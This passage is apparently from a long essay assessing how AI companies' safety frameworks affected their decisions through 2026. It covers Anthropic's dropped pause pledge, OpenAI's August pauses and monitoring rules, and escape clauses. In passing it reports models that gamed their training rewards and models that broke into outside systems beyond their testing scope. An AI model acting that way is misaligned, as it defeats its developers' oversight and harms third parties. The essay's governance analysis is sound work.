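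The report continued to affect decisions after publication. When people discussed whether to grant a customer an exemption or change how the filters worked, someone would often point out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in the next update. Anthropic could still make the change if it had a good reason, but it would have to defend it to people who had read the earlier version. Karnofsky thinks this generally discouraged changes that would increase risk. San Francisco's parking rules had a similar effect on developers who wanted more parking than the standard amount.

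This only works on changes that somebody proposes. People don't have to think about how to explain a filter that isn't running if they haven't noticed the problem.

#### How far to trust the account

Karnofsky is judging a policy he helped devise, at a company that employs him. His criticisms are also convenient for him, because they support the new version, which he had spent about a year pushing for. But he includes details that don't help him, such as his doubts about the value of the filters and his admission that he had put too much emphasis on protecting weights.

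There is a little support from elsewhere in the company. In a report on the risk of misalignment in Anthropic's models, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) state that the policy had so far come into force mainly over human misuse, which fits the story about jailbreaks. They wrote the report as practice for duties that the policy might impose later, so the policy was producing work on misalignment before any model had triggered those duties. But Karnofsky is one of the report's four main authors, so the report is hardly independent confirmation. Testimony from the engineers and product managers who changed their plans would be much stronger evidence.

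He expects the Roadmap to create urgency more effectively than the old policy did, because its goals are ambitious but achievable. The early evidence for this is thin. On April 2, Anthropic announced that it had met two of the goals by launching a set of long-shot research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. But it had published the Roadmap only about five weeks earlier, so the work may have been well under way when it set the goals.

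### The pressure against declaring a threshold crossed

Karnofsky thought the old policy's higher tiers worked much less well. Anthropic's staff generally understood them to require protection against state-backed hackers once a model could help experts develop new weapons or could automate AI research. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach such abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it almost as severely.

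He says the urgency of the earlier work disappeared. Staff could gamble on projects that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

The requirement also affected how Anthropic assessed its models. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, its own policy would have required it to pause or slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments. He may be right, but he was under the same pressure, so he isn't in a good position to tell.

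Pressure of this kind has more effect when the evidence leaves room for interpretation. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests by February 2026, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Such a survey is easier to interpret in the company's favour than a low test score. That spring, in the system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic acknowledged that its judgements of model capabilities were becoming more subjective. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any previous model.

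Anthropic never applied the higher tiers of its old framework to this model. It began using an early version of the model internally on February 24, the same day it announced version 3 of the framework, which dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did.

Karnofsky expected Anthropic to find it easier to be honest about risk once less was at stake in each declaration. Two later disclosures give this prediction some support. In its August Risk Report, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports. Anthropic also said in an amended prospectus, which Zinner describes, that it had met the threshold for automated research. But the prospectus statement came five days after METR's review, so outside scrutiny may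 have prompted it as much as the lower stakes did.

A company under pressure can also change the threshold instead of its verdict on the model. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's current threshold for new biological weapons covers only models that could substitute for scarce human experts. He finds that reasonable as the main scenario but worries that it ignores other routes. There is no evidence that commercial pressure caused the change to this threshold. More generally, he expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the lab will adjust the threshold or find another way to ignore it.

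OpenAI's framework also attaches a serious consequence to its top level, yet OpenAI declared that Astra had reached it, probably because the consequence was manageable. OpenAI has to halt further development of a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It can then resume development if the safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI could do this in weeks, whereas Karnofsky thought Anthropic might have needed years to meet its old requirements. Two companies are too few to prove anything, but the difference fits his view that hard but achievable requirements get better results than impossible ones.

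### What stopped at OpenAI in August, and why

In February, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe a safety framework would make any leading AI company pause or slow down significantly on its own. Six months later, OpenAI paused some of its AI development. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that this was the first time the company had done so in response to safety concerns.

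OpenAI's statements describe four stoppages, not a single pause that followed a Critical rating for Astra. Most of them involved reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| What OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | Reason OpenAI gave | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the Hugging Face breach in July | The breach | Gradually, after a check of each type of work |
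| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | For two weeks after the breach | To harden its research systems and expand monitoring | After the two weeks, on a smaller scale and under stricter controls |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 | To set higher standards for safety and security | August 28 |
| Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | August 7 | Astra might be Critical | As each piece of work met the new standard |

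The two-week pause is only loosely connected to the framework. On August 18, OpenAI said it was slowing down because of both the breach and the early evidence about Astra. On September 1, it described the two weeks as a pause that followed the breach and said the purpose was to harden its training systems.

The fourth stoppage is the best candidate for a decision that the framework altered. OpenAI announced the new controls within a day of concluding that it could not rule out the Critical level, and cited the framework as the reason. Its general monitoring rule covered reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model. From August 7, OpenAI also required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, for any purpose. The breach alone does not easily explain this extra requirement, because it applied only to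 Astra, which had played no part in the breach, and followed directly from the judgement about the Critical level.

Still, OpenAI would probably have stopped some work without a framework. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold and doesn't treat cyberattacks as one of its main threats, but after its models broke into real systems during tests, the company paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. OpenAI's framework probably mattered more for deciding which model received the strictest treatment, and for getting OpenAI to act before it had established that Astra was Critical.

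It's debatable whether these events prove Karnofsky wrong. OpenAI says they came at great cost and delayed its frontier research. But smaller training runs and product work continued, and the largest run restarted four days before OpenAI formally declared Astra Critical. When it made the declaration, OpenAI was already preparing to release the model.

The framework also affected the terms of that release. OpenAI delayed parts of it while strengthening the safeguards, and initially offered Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expected the safeguards to hinder customers more than it ultimately wanted, which is some evidence that it weighed safety against usefulness. But OpenAI would have had other reasons to be careful with a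 model this good at breaking into well-defended systems, including legal liability and its reputation after the breach.

Records of the discussion would help distinguish these motives. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's announcements about Astra include the company's conclusions but not the group's advice, so an outsider can't tell whether anyone argued for an earlier release and lost.

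OpenAI's new monitoring procedure could leave a better record. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An assessor with access to the logs could check what the teams did after each alert and how quickly, including whether they ever let an important run continue when they were expected to pause it.

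### Models that Anthropic held back

Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners, for defensive work, and did not put it on general sale. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic states that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". There is good reason to believe this, because the company could easily have let readers assume that its framework had required the restriction.

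In the discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, one reading of the footnote was that the policy had failed to control the release. A commenter replied that Anthropic may have meant only that the model posed a specific danger, different from those the policy was written to address. These readings are compatible. The policy did not require caution about the model's most worrying capability, and Anthropic was cautious anyway. Mowshowitz expects labs to behave this way when a model is obviously risky but hasn't technically crossed a threshold.

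Anthropic later released a more capable model in two forms. According to their shared system card, Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a few trusted partners can use it. The policy is a likely reason for the restrictions on biology, since it covers biological weapons and Anthropic had spent years building filters to satisfy it. The restrictions on cybersecurity look more like a continuation of the decision on Mythos Preview. An evaluator should therefore credit the framework with only part of this release plan.

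The policy seems to have played even less of a role in Anthropic's decision to keep its Model 2 internal. Axios quotes the company as saying that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. Mowshowitz suggests that the model might also be too specialised to sell, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors catch up. He notes that it was only about a month's progress ahead on Anthropic's general index of ability but did much better on a test of research work, which would fit a model built for internal use. Nothing Anthropic has said suggests that it planned to release Model 2 and that the policy stopped it.

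The policy did affect what the public knows about Model 2. Version 3 requires Risk Reports to cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, and the company disclosed Model 2 in its August report. Without that rule, outsiders might never have heard of it. Keeping the model internal does little to reduce some of the risks the policy covers, such as a model speeding up AI research or sabotaging the company's work. Axios reports that Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic tasks and generating data.

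Some of Anthropic's more expensive safety decisions in 2026 appear to have had little to do with its framework. In February the company threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it banned changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them, and found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. Anthropic attributes these decisions to faults its staff found in training, which they could identify without a capability threshold.

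### Google DeepMind and Meta

There is much less evidence about the other large developers. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said that it had built its framework into its procedures for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. This suggests that the people running the evaluations knew what the framework required, but it doesn't show that the framework ever led the company to delay or restrict a model.

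Google DeepMind has also published framework assessments of particular models. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF report* describes how someone might use the model to cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cautions that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain. Such a report could record a real debate about whether to release the model, or staff could have written it after their managers had settled on a release date. A reader would struggle to tell which from the finished document.

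The timing of a safety report can help show whether a framework influenced a release, and in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro it reflects poorly on Google DeepMind. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing the company of violating its safety commitments, in a dispute over the model's delayed safety report. Google DeepMind may have finished its tests on time and published the results late, but outsiders couldn't use the report to question the release until it was published.

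In a later update, Google DeepMind (2025) said that it applies safeguards before models reach its thresholds, as part of normal development. This is sensible, but it makes the framework's influence harder to detect, because less may change when a model crosses a threshold. The company added "tracked capability levels" in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that version, welcomes the new levels but finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

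Meta had an obvious occasion to use its framework in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by Rep. Lieu's office, mentions Meta's disclosure that a model under development had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company mistakenly left the model with internet access. Meta's framework covers cybersecurity, so its managers should at least have asked whether the incident changed their assessment of the model. It isn't publicly known whether they did.

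## When is departing from a framework good judgement?

Leiden's officials had good reason to let developers build low-rise homes where the plan called for towers, because buyers no longer wanted towers. A company that departs from its safety framework may have an equally good reason, or it may be avoiding a rule just as it becomes burdensome. Either way, it will call the departure good judgement. How the company departs is a first clue to its reason, since only some ways of departing require it to explain itself to somebody else.

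### Breaches, escape clauses, exceptions and rewrites

A breach is a failure to do what the framework requires while the requirement is still in force. In October 2024, after the first year of its RSP, Anthropic disclosed four shortfalls. It had finished a round of tests three days late. It had also replaced some placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage may have required an update. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy specified.

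An escape clause lets a company relax its own requirements under stated conditions, so a company that uses one is still following its framework, at least formally. Similarly, San Francisco's parking rules let developers build more than the standard number of spaces with special permission.

A one-off exception excuses one case and leaves the rule in place for everyone else. The planning equivalent is a variance, where an owner typically asks a zoning board to relax a rule that causes unusual hardship on one plot, for example because it is too narrow for the required gap between houses. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed something similar. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve a quicker substitute, as long as it gave the same level of assurance. Unlike a zoning board, though, Anthropic's executives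 would have been ruling on their own request.

Rewriting a framework changes the rule for all future cases, just as amending a city's plan does. A city council normally has to hold a public hearing before it votes on an amendment, whereas Anthropic promises only to publish a new version of its framework on or before the day it takes effect.

| Departure | Equivalent in planning | What it could look like at an AI company |
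|---|---|---|
| Breach | Violation | The company finishes required tests late |
| Use of an escape clause | Special permission under the existing rules | The company weakens its filters because a rival has released a similar model without any |
| One-off exception | Variance | The company keeps a model's weights on an isolated network until the required security is ready |
| Rewrite | Plan amendment | The company replaces a promise to pause with a recommendation to the whole industry |

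A company may miss a requirement and then revise it. After falling short of four of its rules in 2024, Anthropic changed three of them. It lengthened the interval between tests, cleared up the ambiguity about tasks and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. For the fourth, it began to track the gaps in its testing. The changes may well have been sensible, and Anthropic disclosed its reasons for them. But an auditor who looked only at the new version of the framework would not learn that the company had missed the old requirements.

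Rewriting a framework can also have the same effect as granting an exception for one case. American courts are suspicious of "spot zoning", in which a council amends its zoning map to suit a single plot. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. On May 14, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated employees and by any employee working for a foreign state. Later that month, it activated ASL-3 for the first time.

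Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting past the filters, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to it. This may be right, and Karnofsky thinks the stricter reading of the standard was unrealistic anyway. But the company reached this conclusion just before it had to meet the standard, which is a bad time to decide how strict a standard should be.

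### Why keep discretion, and why give it up?

The case for discretion is that a company knows more when it has to act than when it made the commitment. Anthropic's early threshold for models that can copy themselves, for example, turned out to be too cautious. Karnofsky argues that a rigid commitment helps only if the company foresaw the future well enough to choose the right action, and otherwise makes the right action harder. Staff who think a rule is unreasonable may also follow its letter but ignore its purpose, or turn against safety rules in general.

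People usually argue for giving up discretion with the story of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He expected his judgement to fail when he heard them, so he made the decision beforehand. An AI company can expect a similar failure when a model is ready and a rival is about to release one. Waiting hurts the company immediately, while the harm it might prevent is uncertain and would fall mostly on other people. Intelligent managers in that position will be able to find reasons to go ahead.

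Suppose a rule calls for ten pauses, of which seven are justified and three are needless. A company that always obeys will make all three needless pauses. A company with discretion might avoid them, but pressure might also lead it to talk itself out of four justified pauses and go ahead despite the danger. Someone who thinks even one of those four decisions could cause irreversible harm will want the company bound by the rule. Karnofsky would reply that a needless pause can also be dangerous, if it lets a less careful company take the lead.

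Dropping a promise is easier to justify if the company has learned something relevant since making it. Leiden's planners, for example, learned only after making their plan that buyers disliked towers. Commercial pressure usually isn't new information, because a promise to pause is only worth making if the company expects pressure not to pause. That pressure is a reason to drop the promise only if it is much stronger than anyone expected or has different effects.

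Anthropic's first policy had a procedure for correcting bad rules, so that handling them wasn't left entirely to judgement at the time. If a test suggested that a model was near the next safety level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic was to pause training and investigate. If it found that the test had been too cautious, it would write a better one and update the policy with the board's approval before continuing. The investigators would have been under pressure to find fault with the test, but training would have stopped while they investigated.

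### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In version 1 of the RSP, Anthropic promised to stop making its models more capable, or to hold back new ones, if its safety procedures fell behind. In version 2.2, it still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In version 3, it listed steps the whole industry should take to keep the risk low and added, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

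| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | What competitors' behaviour could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its models outpaced its safeguards | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | If it could not put the required security, or an equally good substitute, in place | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was crossing a threshold without equivalent ones |
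| 3.0, February 2026 | In two situations that depend on what competitors are doing | Whether Anthropic has to meet the stricter standards at all |

In version 1, Anthropic's example of an extreme emergency was a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in a situation where AI could help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public as far as it could. In a footnote on more ordinary competition, Anthropic wrote that the fact that other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It wanted to avoid a race to the bottom.

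The second version had a much broader clause, also in a footnote. Under it, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to pass one, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. GovAI concludes that all of the commitments were therefore conditional in principle.

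The rewrite did more than use this clause. Anthropic had feared that careful companies would pause while careless ones continued, but in version 3 it acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old clause covered the case where somebody else crossed a threshold first, whereas Anthropic is now prepared to be first. Anthropic also changed its default. It used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and promises stronger ones only if competitors have them or if it has a clear lead.

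The old policy required security against state-backed hackers once a model could dramatically accelerate AI research. In version 3, this became a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic also removed a lower threshold, for models that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing aims of their own.

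That lower threshold was close to applying when Anthropic removed it, so not all the rules the company changed were a long way from affecting it. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Removing the threshold probably didn't save the company much work, because it had already volunteered to write reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, and its new Risk Reports cover the same subject. It also kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

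### The argument for dropping the pledge

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

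The other two reasons were that the American government had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety rules, and that some of the requirements at higher levels might be impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cited a report by the RAND research institute, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, and few outsiders would have noticed. To its credit, it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

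Karnofsky's main concern is that a company may be unable to show that a model is safe, but also not yet able to convince others that it is dangerous. He expects Anthropic to be in this position for a long time. He thinks that if it paused during that time, it would look alarmist, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also rejects the idea that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would stop if it could trust the others to. He believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity.

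He doesn't rule out a pause. He has a private document describing when he thinks Anthropic should pause on its own, but he isn't confident enough in those conditions to turn them into a commitment. This position is honest, but it does little for people outside the company, who can't tell whether the conditions have been met. If Anthropic published even a tentative list, others could ask why it had carried on after meeting them.

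Anthropic seems to have learned only some of this since 2023. It had already considered in version 1 that competitors might be less careful, and decided that this was no excuse. The political change is more likely to have been new to it, because it had hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time its models reached the higher thresholds. The ambiguity of the tests was partly new. Anthropic had called dangerous-capability testing a young field in 2023, but it seems not to have expected that a year of work on biological risk would settle so little. Karnofsky, however, says that the weak prospects for regulation weren't a recent discovery, and that the main reason for the rewrite was to fix flaws in the policy's design.

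#### GovAI's three options

GovAI's researchers reacted rather negatively to version 3 at first, mainly because of the pledge, and became more positive after studying it. They see three courses that Anthropic could have taken:

- It could have kept the pledge and actually paused when its safeguards weren't ready. It would then have fallen behind and, in its own view, lost its ability to do safety research.
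- It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause when the time came. This would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot.
- It could drop the pledge, explain why and add other measures, as it did.

They prefer the last of these because they think it's better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a commitment the company won't follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought dropping the promise was a smaller loss than it seemed.

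The objection to the escape clause also applies to version 3, though less strongly. If Anthropic's executives rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. The report must also compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. These are good requirements, but the executives can avoid them by concluding that the risk is low in absolute terms, so they still have a reason to lean towards that conclusion.

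Anthropic could also have written the new policy in advance and brought it into force only if it had to use the escape clause. Karnofsky doesn't think this would obviously have been wrong. He decided against it partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans for what to work on. He also expected that if Anthropic used the clause and nobody outside reacted, other companies would learn that they could scrap commitments as soon as keeping them became inconvenient.

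But they could learn the same thing from the rewrite. The advantage of waiting is that Anthropic would have had to say that a particular model was crossing a line without the safeguards the company had promised. Chris Painter of METR worried about losing such moments. He liked the new emphasis on transparent reporting, but thought that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

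### What the critics had relied on

Anthropic had encouraged people to take its pledge to pause seriously. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's support for policies like the RSP, the company called the pledge "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. In version 1 of the RSP, it promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause, and said it expected most later changes to be incremental.

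Some of its employees went further. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic staff told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course. He also points to a public exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read it. Hubinger now says he was describing what the conditions were, not claiming that they would never change. That is a fair reading of his exact words, but a reader who wanted to know whether Anthropic would pause would have got the wrong idea.

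Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held to account for making a promise it was bound to break. Mowshowitz largely agrees. He thanks Anthropic for announcing the change early instead of quietly breaking its promise later, but thinks the change has made future agreements harder, both among companies and with governments. He writes that from now on there are "no commitments, only statements of intent".

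Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, makes the most specific accusation. He argues that the point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when conditions are unfavourable. He says that Anthropic and its staff used the pledge to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider stricter regulation. If he is right about the last use, the pledge may have done lasting harm by helping to prevent regulation that governments are now less willing to consider.

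Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded much of this. He said the company and many of its staff, himself included, had presented the commitments in 2023 and 2024 as far more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this poor judgement and accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment. But he disputed the claim about regulation, saying Anthropic had meant its voluntary commitments to make similar laws more likely by showing that they worked. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied that the change was a U-turn and said it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead.

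Thomas also revealed that staff could see early discussion of a policy like version 3 from January 2025. Four months later, Anthropic published version 2.2 and still described it as a public commitment not to proceed without adequate safeguards. The company was entitled to debate its policy in private, and early drafts are often abandoned. But people outside were deciding whether to work there or support it while some of its staff were arguing for dropping the central promise.

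The critics and Karnofsky disagree most about how people should react when a company loosens a promise. Karnofsky wants them to ask only whether the new policy is better, without assuming that loosening is bad in itself. Mowshowitz replies that public anger was the only thing enforcing the promise. Anthropic could release itself from the promise, because its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could propose a new policy and the board could approve it. If outsiders had agreed in advance not to mind, nothing would have held the company to its promise. Mowshowitz has the stronger argument. A company can be right to break a promise and still owe something to the people who relied on it, and if it faces no consequences for breaking the promise, people will have less reason to trust its next one.

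Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the RSP. Ruben Bloom, another critic, saw a pattern in Anthropic's commitments. In 2022, Anthropic employees told him that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. Later, he says, the company abandoned that commitment and the RSP became the new reason to trust it. Mowshowitz also had the impression that Anthropic had made the earlier promise. He allows that it may never strictly have done so, but says the company knew people were relying on the promise and didn't correct them.

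Some outsiders also supported the change. The researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, thought voluntary slowdowns had been a good idea in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement. He no longer considers such an agreement plausible, so he now thinks racing gives the best chance of a good result.

### Escape clauses at other labs

METR suggested an escape clause when it first proposed safety frameworks in 2023. A company could continue development if it believed the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways to prevent that risk, including campaigning hard for regulation. But it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its development was no longer safe.

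OpenAI included a narrower version in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. If another company develops or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm this and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to support that claim.

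Google DeepMind left itself more room to depart from its framework. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted them itself might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic moved to a similar position a year later, and the change drew much more publicity because Anthropic had started with a firmer promise.

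| Provision | What has to happen first | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 | A reckless actor makes a global catastrophe imminent | Consult governments and make its case publicly where possible |
| Anthropic, version 2 | Another developer crosses a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
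| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Announce the change, stay safer than that developer and avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Others don't adopt similar protocols | Nothing specific |

OpenAI's clause is the best of these because an outsider could check more of it. A company that uses it has to publicly name a change in the world. The promise to stay safer than the other developer guarantees little if that developer has almost no safeguards, because OpenAI could then remove most of its own and still be safer. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether that condition has been met.

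All such clauses share a problem that comes from the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk one company adds to what others already pose. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models. Each can truthfully say that removing its filters would add little danger if the other four had already removed theirs. Once one company removes its filters, each of the others has a slightly better excuse than the last, until none of them has filters, even though no single decision after the first added much risk. Anthropic uses similar reasoning to argue that only industry-wide rules can keep the risk low. This problem is also a reason to make escape clauses hard to use, because every company that uses one strengthens the next company's case.

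### Five tests for a justified departure

A company that goes beyond its framework, for example by delaying a release when no rule requires it, doesn't need to pass a demanding test. A company that loosens its requirements should be able to show five things:

- It stated in advance what would justify the departure.
- It recorded the decision and its reasons at the time.
- Somebody who does not gain from the departure approved it.
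- It put other safeguards in place of the ones it gave up.
- Somebody will check later whether it was right.

In a real emergency, a company might have to act before it could get independent approval. The record and the later check would then matter more.

The February 2026 rewrite only partly passes the test of advance notice. Anthropic had warned that it might revise the policy and, since version 2, that competitors' behaviour might lead it to lower its safeguards. But it acted before the condition in that clause was met, and the change was much larger than the incremental changes it had told people in 2023 to expect. Karnofsky says he always thought of the first policy as a draft that might change completely. Habryka acknowledges that Karnofsky has been consistent about this, unlike many of his colleagues. The disagreement is about whether the public can rely on what a company's staff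 repeatedly tell them or should have to rely on the policy's written caveats.

Anthropic recorded the decision well, though with some gaps. It published the new policy, an official explanation and links to every earlier version, and Karnofsky wrote a long and candid defence. However, the changelog entry for version 3 is two sentences long and refers readers to the explanation, while smaller updates have detailed entries. GovAI also noticed that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the policy without explaining why.

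Independent approval is the weakest part. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A board has a duty to look after the company's interests, and a company in a race gains from being free to continue. The Trust is supposed to represent wider interests, but it can't veto changes under this procedure. Mowshowitz doubts that it provides much protection. Someone with confidence in the board and the Trust will be less worried, but outsiders have no record of what either said.

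Informed people disagree most about the measures Anthropic offered in place of the pledge. These were Risk Reports, a list of public safety goals, and a promise to try to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost. GovAI thinks that they help to compensate for the lost pledge, particularly because the reports cover models that only Anthropic's staff can use. Mowshowitz doubts that a list of aspirations will motivate the company as much as the threat of having to stop. Both could be right. The new measures make it easier to see how dangerous a model is, but the pledge was supposed to prevent Anthropic from building one without adequate safeguards, and reports on a model's risks don't replace that protection.

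How much this matters depends on whether Anthropic would ever have kept the pledge. If it would always have found a way out, the public lost a worthless promise and gained some useful information. If there was even a modest chance that it would have stopped when a model was truly dangerous, the public may have lost more than it gained. OpenAI's pauses in August show that a leading company can stop some of its work for weeks, but not that one would stop for years, which is how long Karnofsky thought meeting the old requirements might take. Anthropic also had options between an impossible promise and a list of goals. GovAI identifies several commitments it could have made without the pledge, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level, and these would have been only a small burden.

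Anthropic has set no date for checking whether it was right to drop the pledge, and nobody has the job of reviewing that decision. The outside firm that reviews its compliance looks only at procedure, and the reviewers of its Risk Reports look at the risk from its models. It helps that in April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of those reports and to approve the reviewers, but this doesn't give anyone the job of reviewing the decision. GovAI has suggested that such a review should look at how well Anthropic carries out its new promises, and whether other companies copy the reports or use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

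Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to treat competition as an excuse to go ahead with almost anything. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever pauses for a long time even though doing so significantly hurts the company. Anthropic paused general releases on November 30, and this could turn out to be such a case, but by December 5 the pause had lasted less than a week.

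## Which outcomes can be measured, and what do they show?

Anthropic published the first safety framework just over three years ago, and no AI model has since caused a catastrophe of the kind these frameworks are supposed to prevent. This is weak evidence that the risk is low, and whether the frameworks deserve any credit is a separate question.

### How little three quiet years prove

If the probability of a catastrophe is the same every year, p, then the probability of three years in a row without one is (1 − p)³. This equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%, so by the common standard of 95% confidence, three years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly risks above 63%. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, but their reasons have to come from something other than the record.

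Counting each company separately lowers the upper limit on one company's annual risk of a catastrophe, but not the limit for the companies together. Eight companies with three years each without a catastrophe make 24 company-years, and the same calculation gives a limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 12%, for a single company. If each of the eight ran that risk, the probability of at least one catastrophe in a given year would be 1 − 0.883⁸, which is 63% again. Getting the limit for one company down to 1% would take about 300 company-years without a catastrophe.

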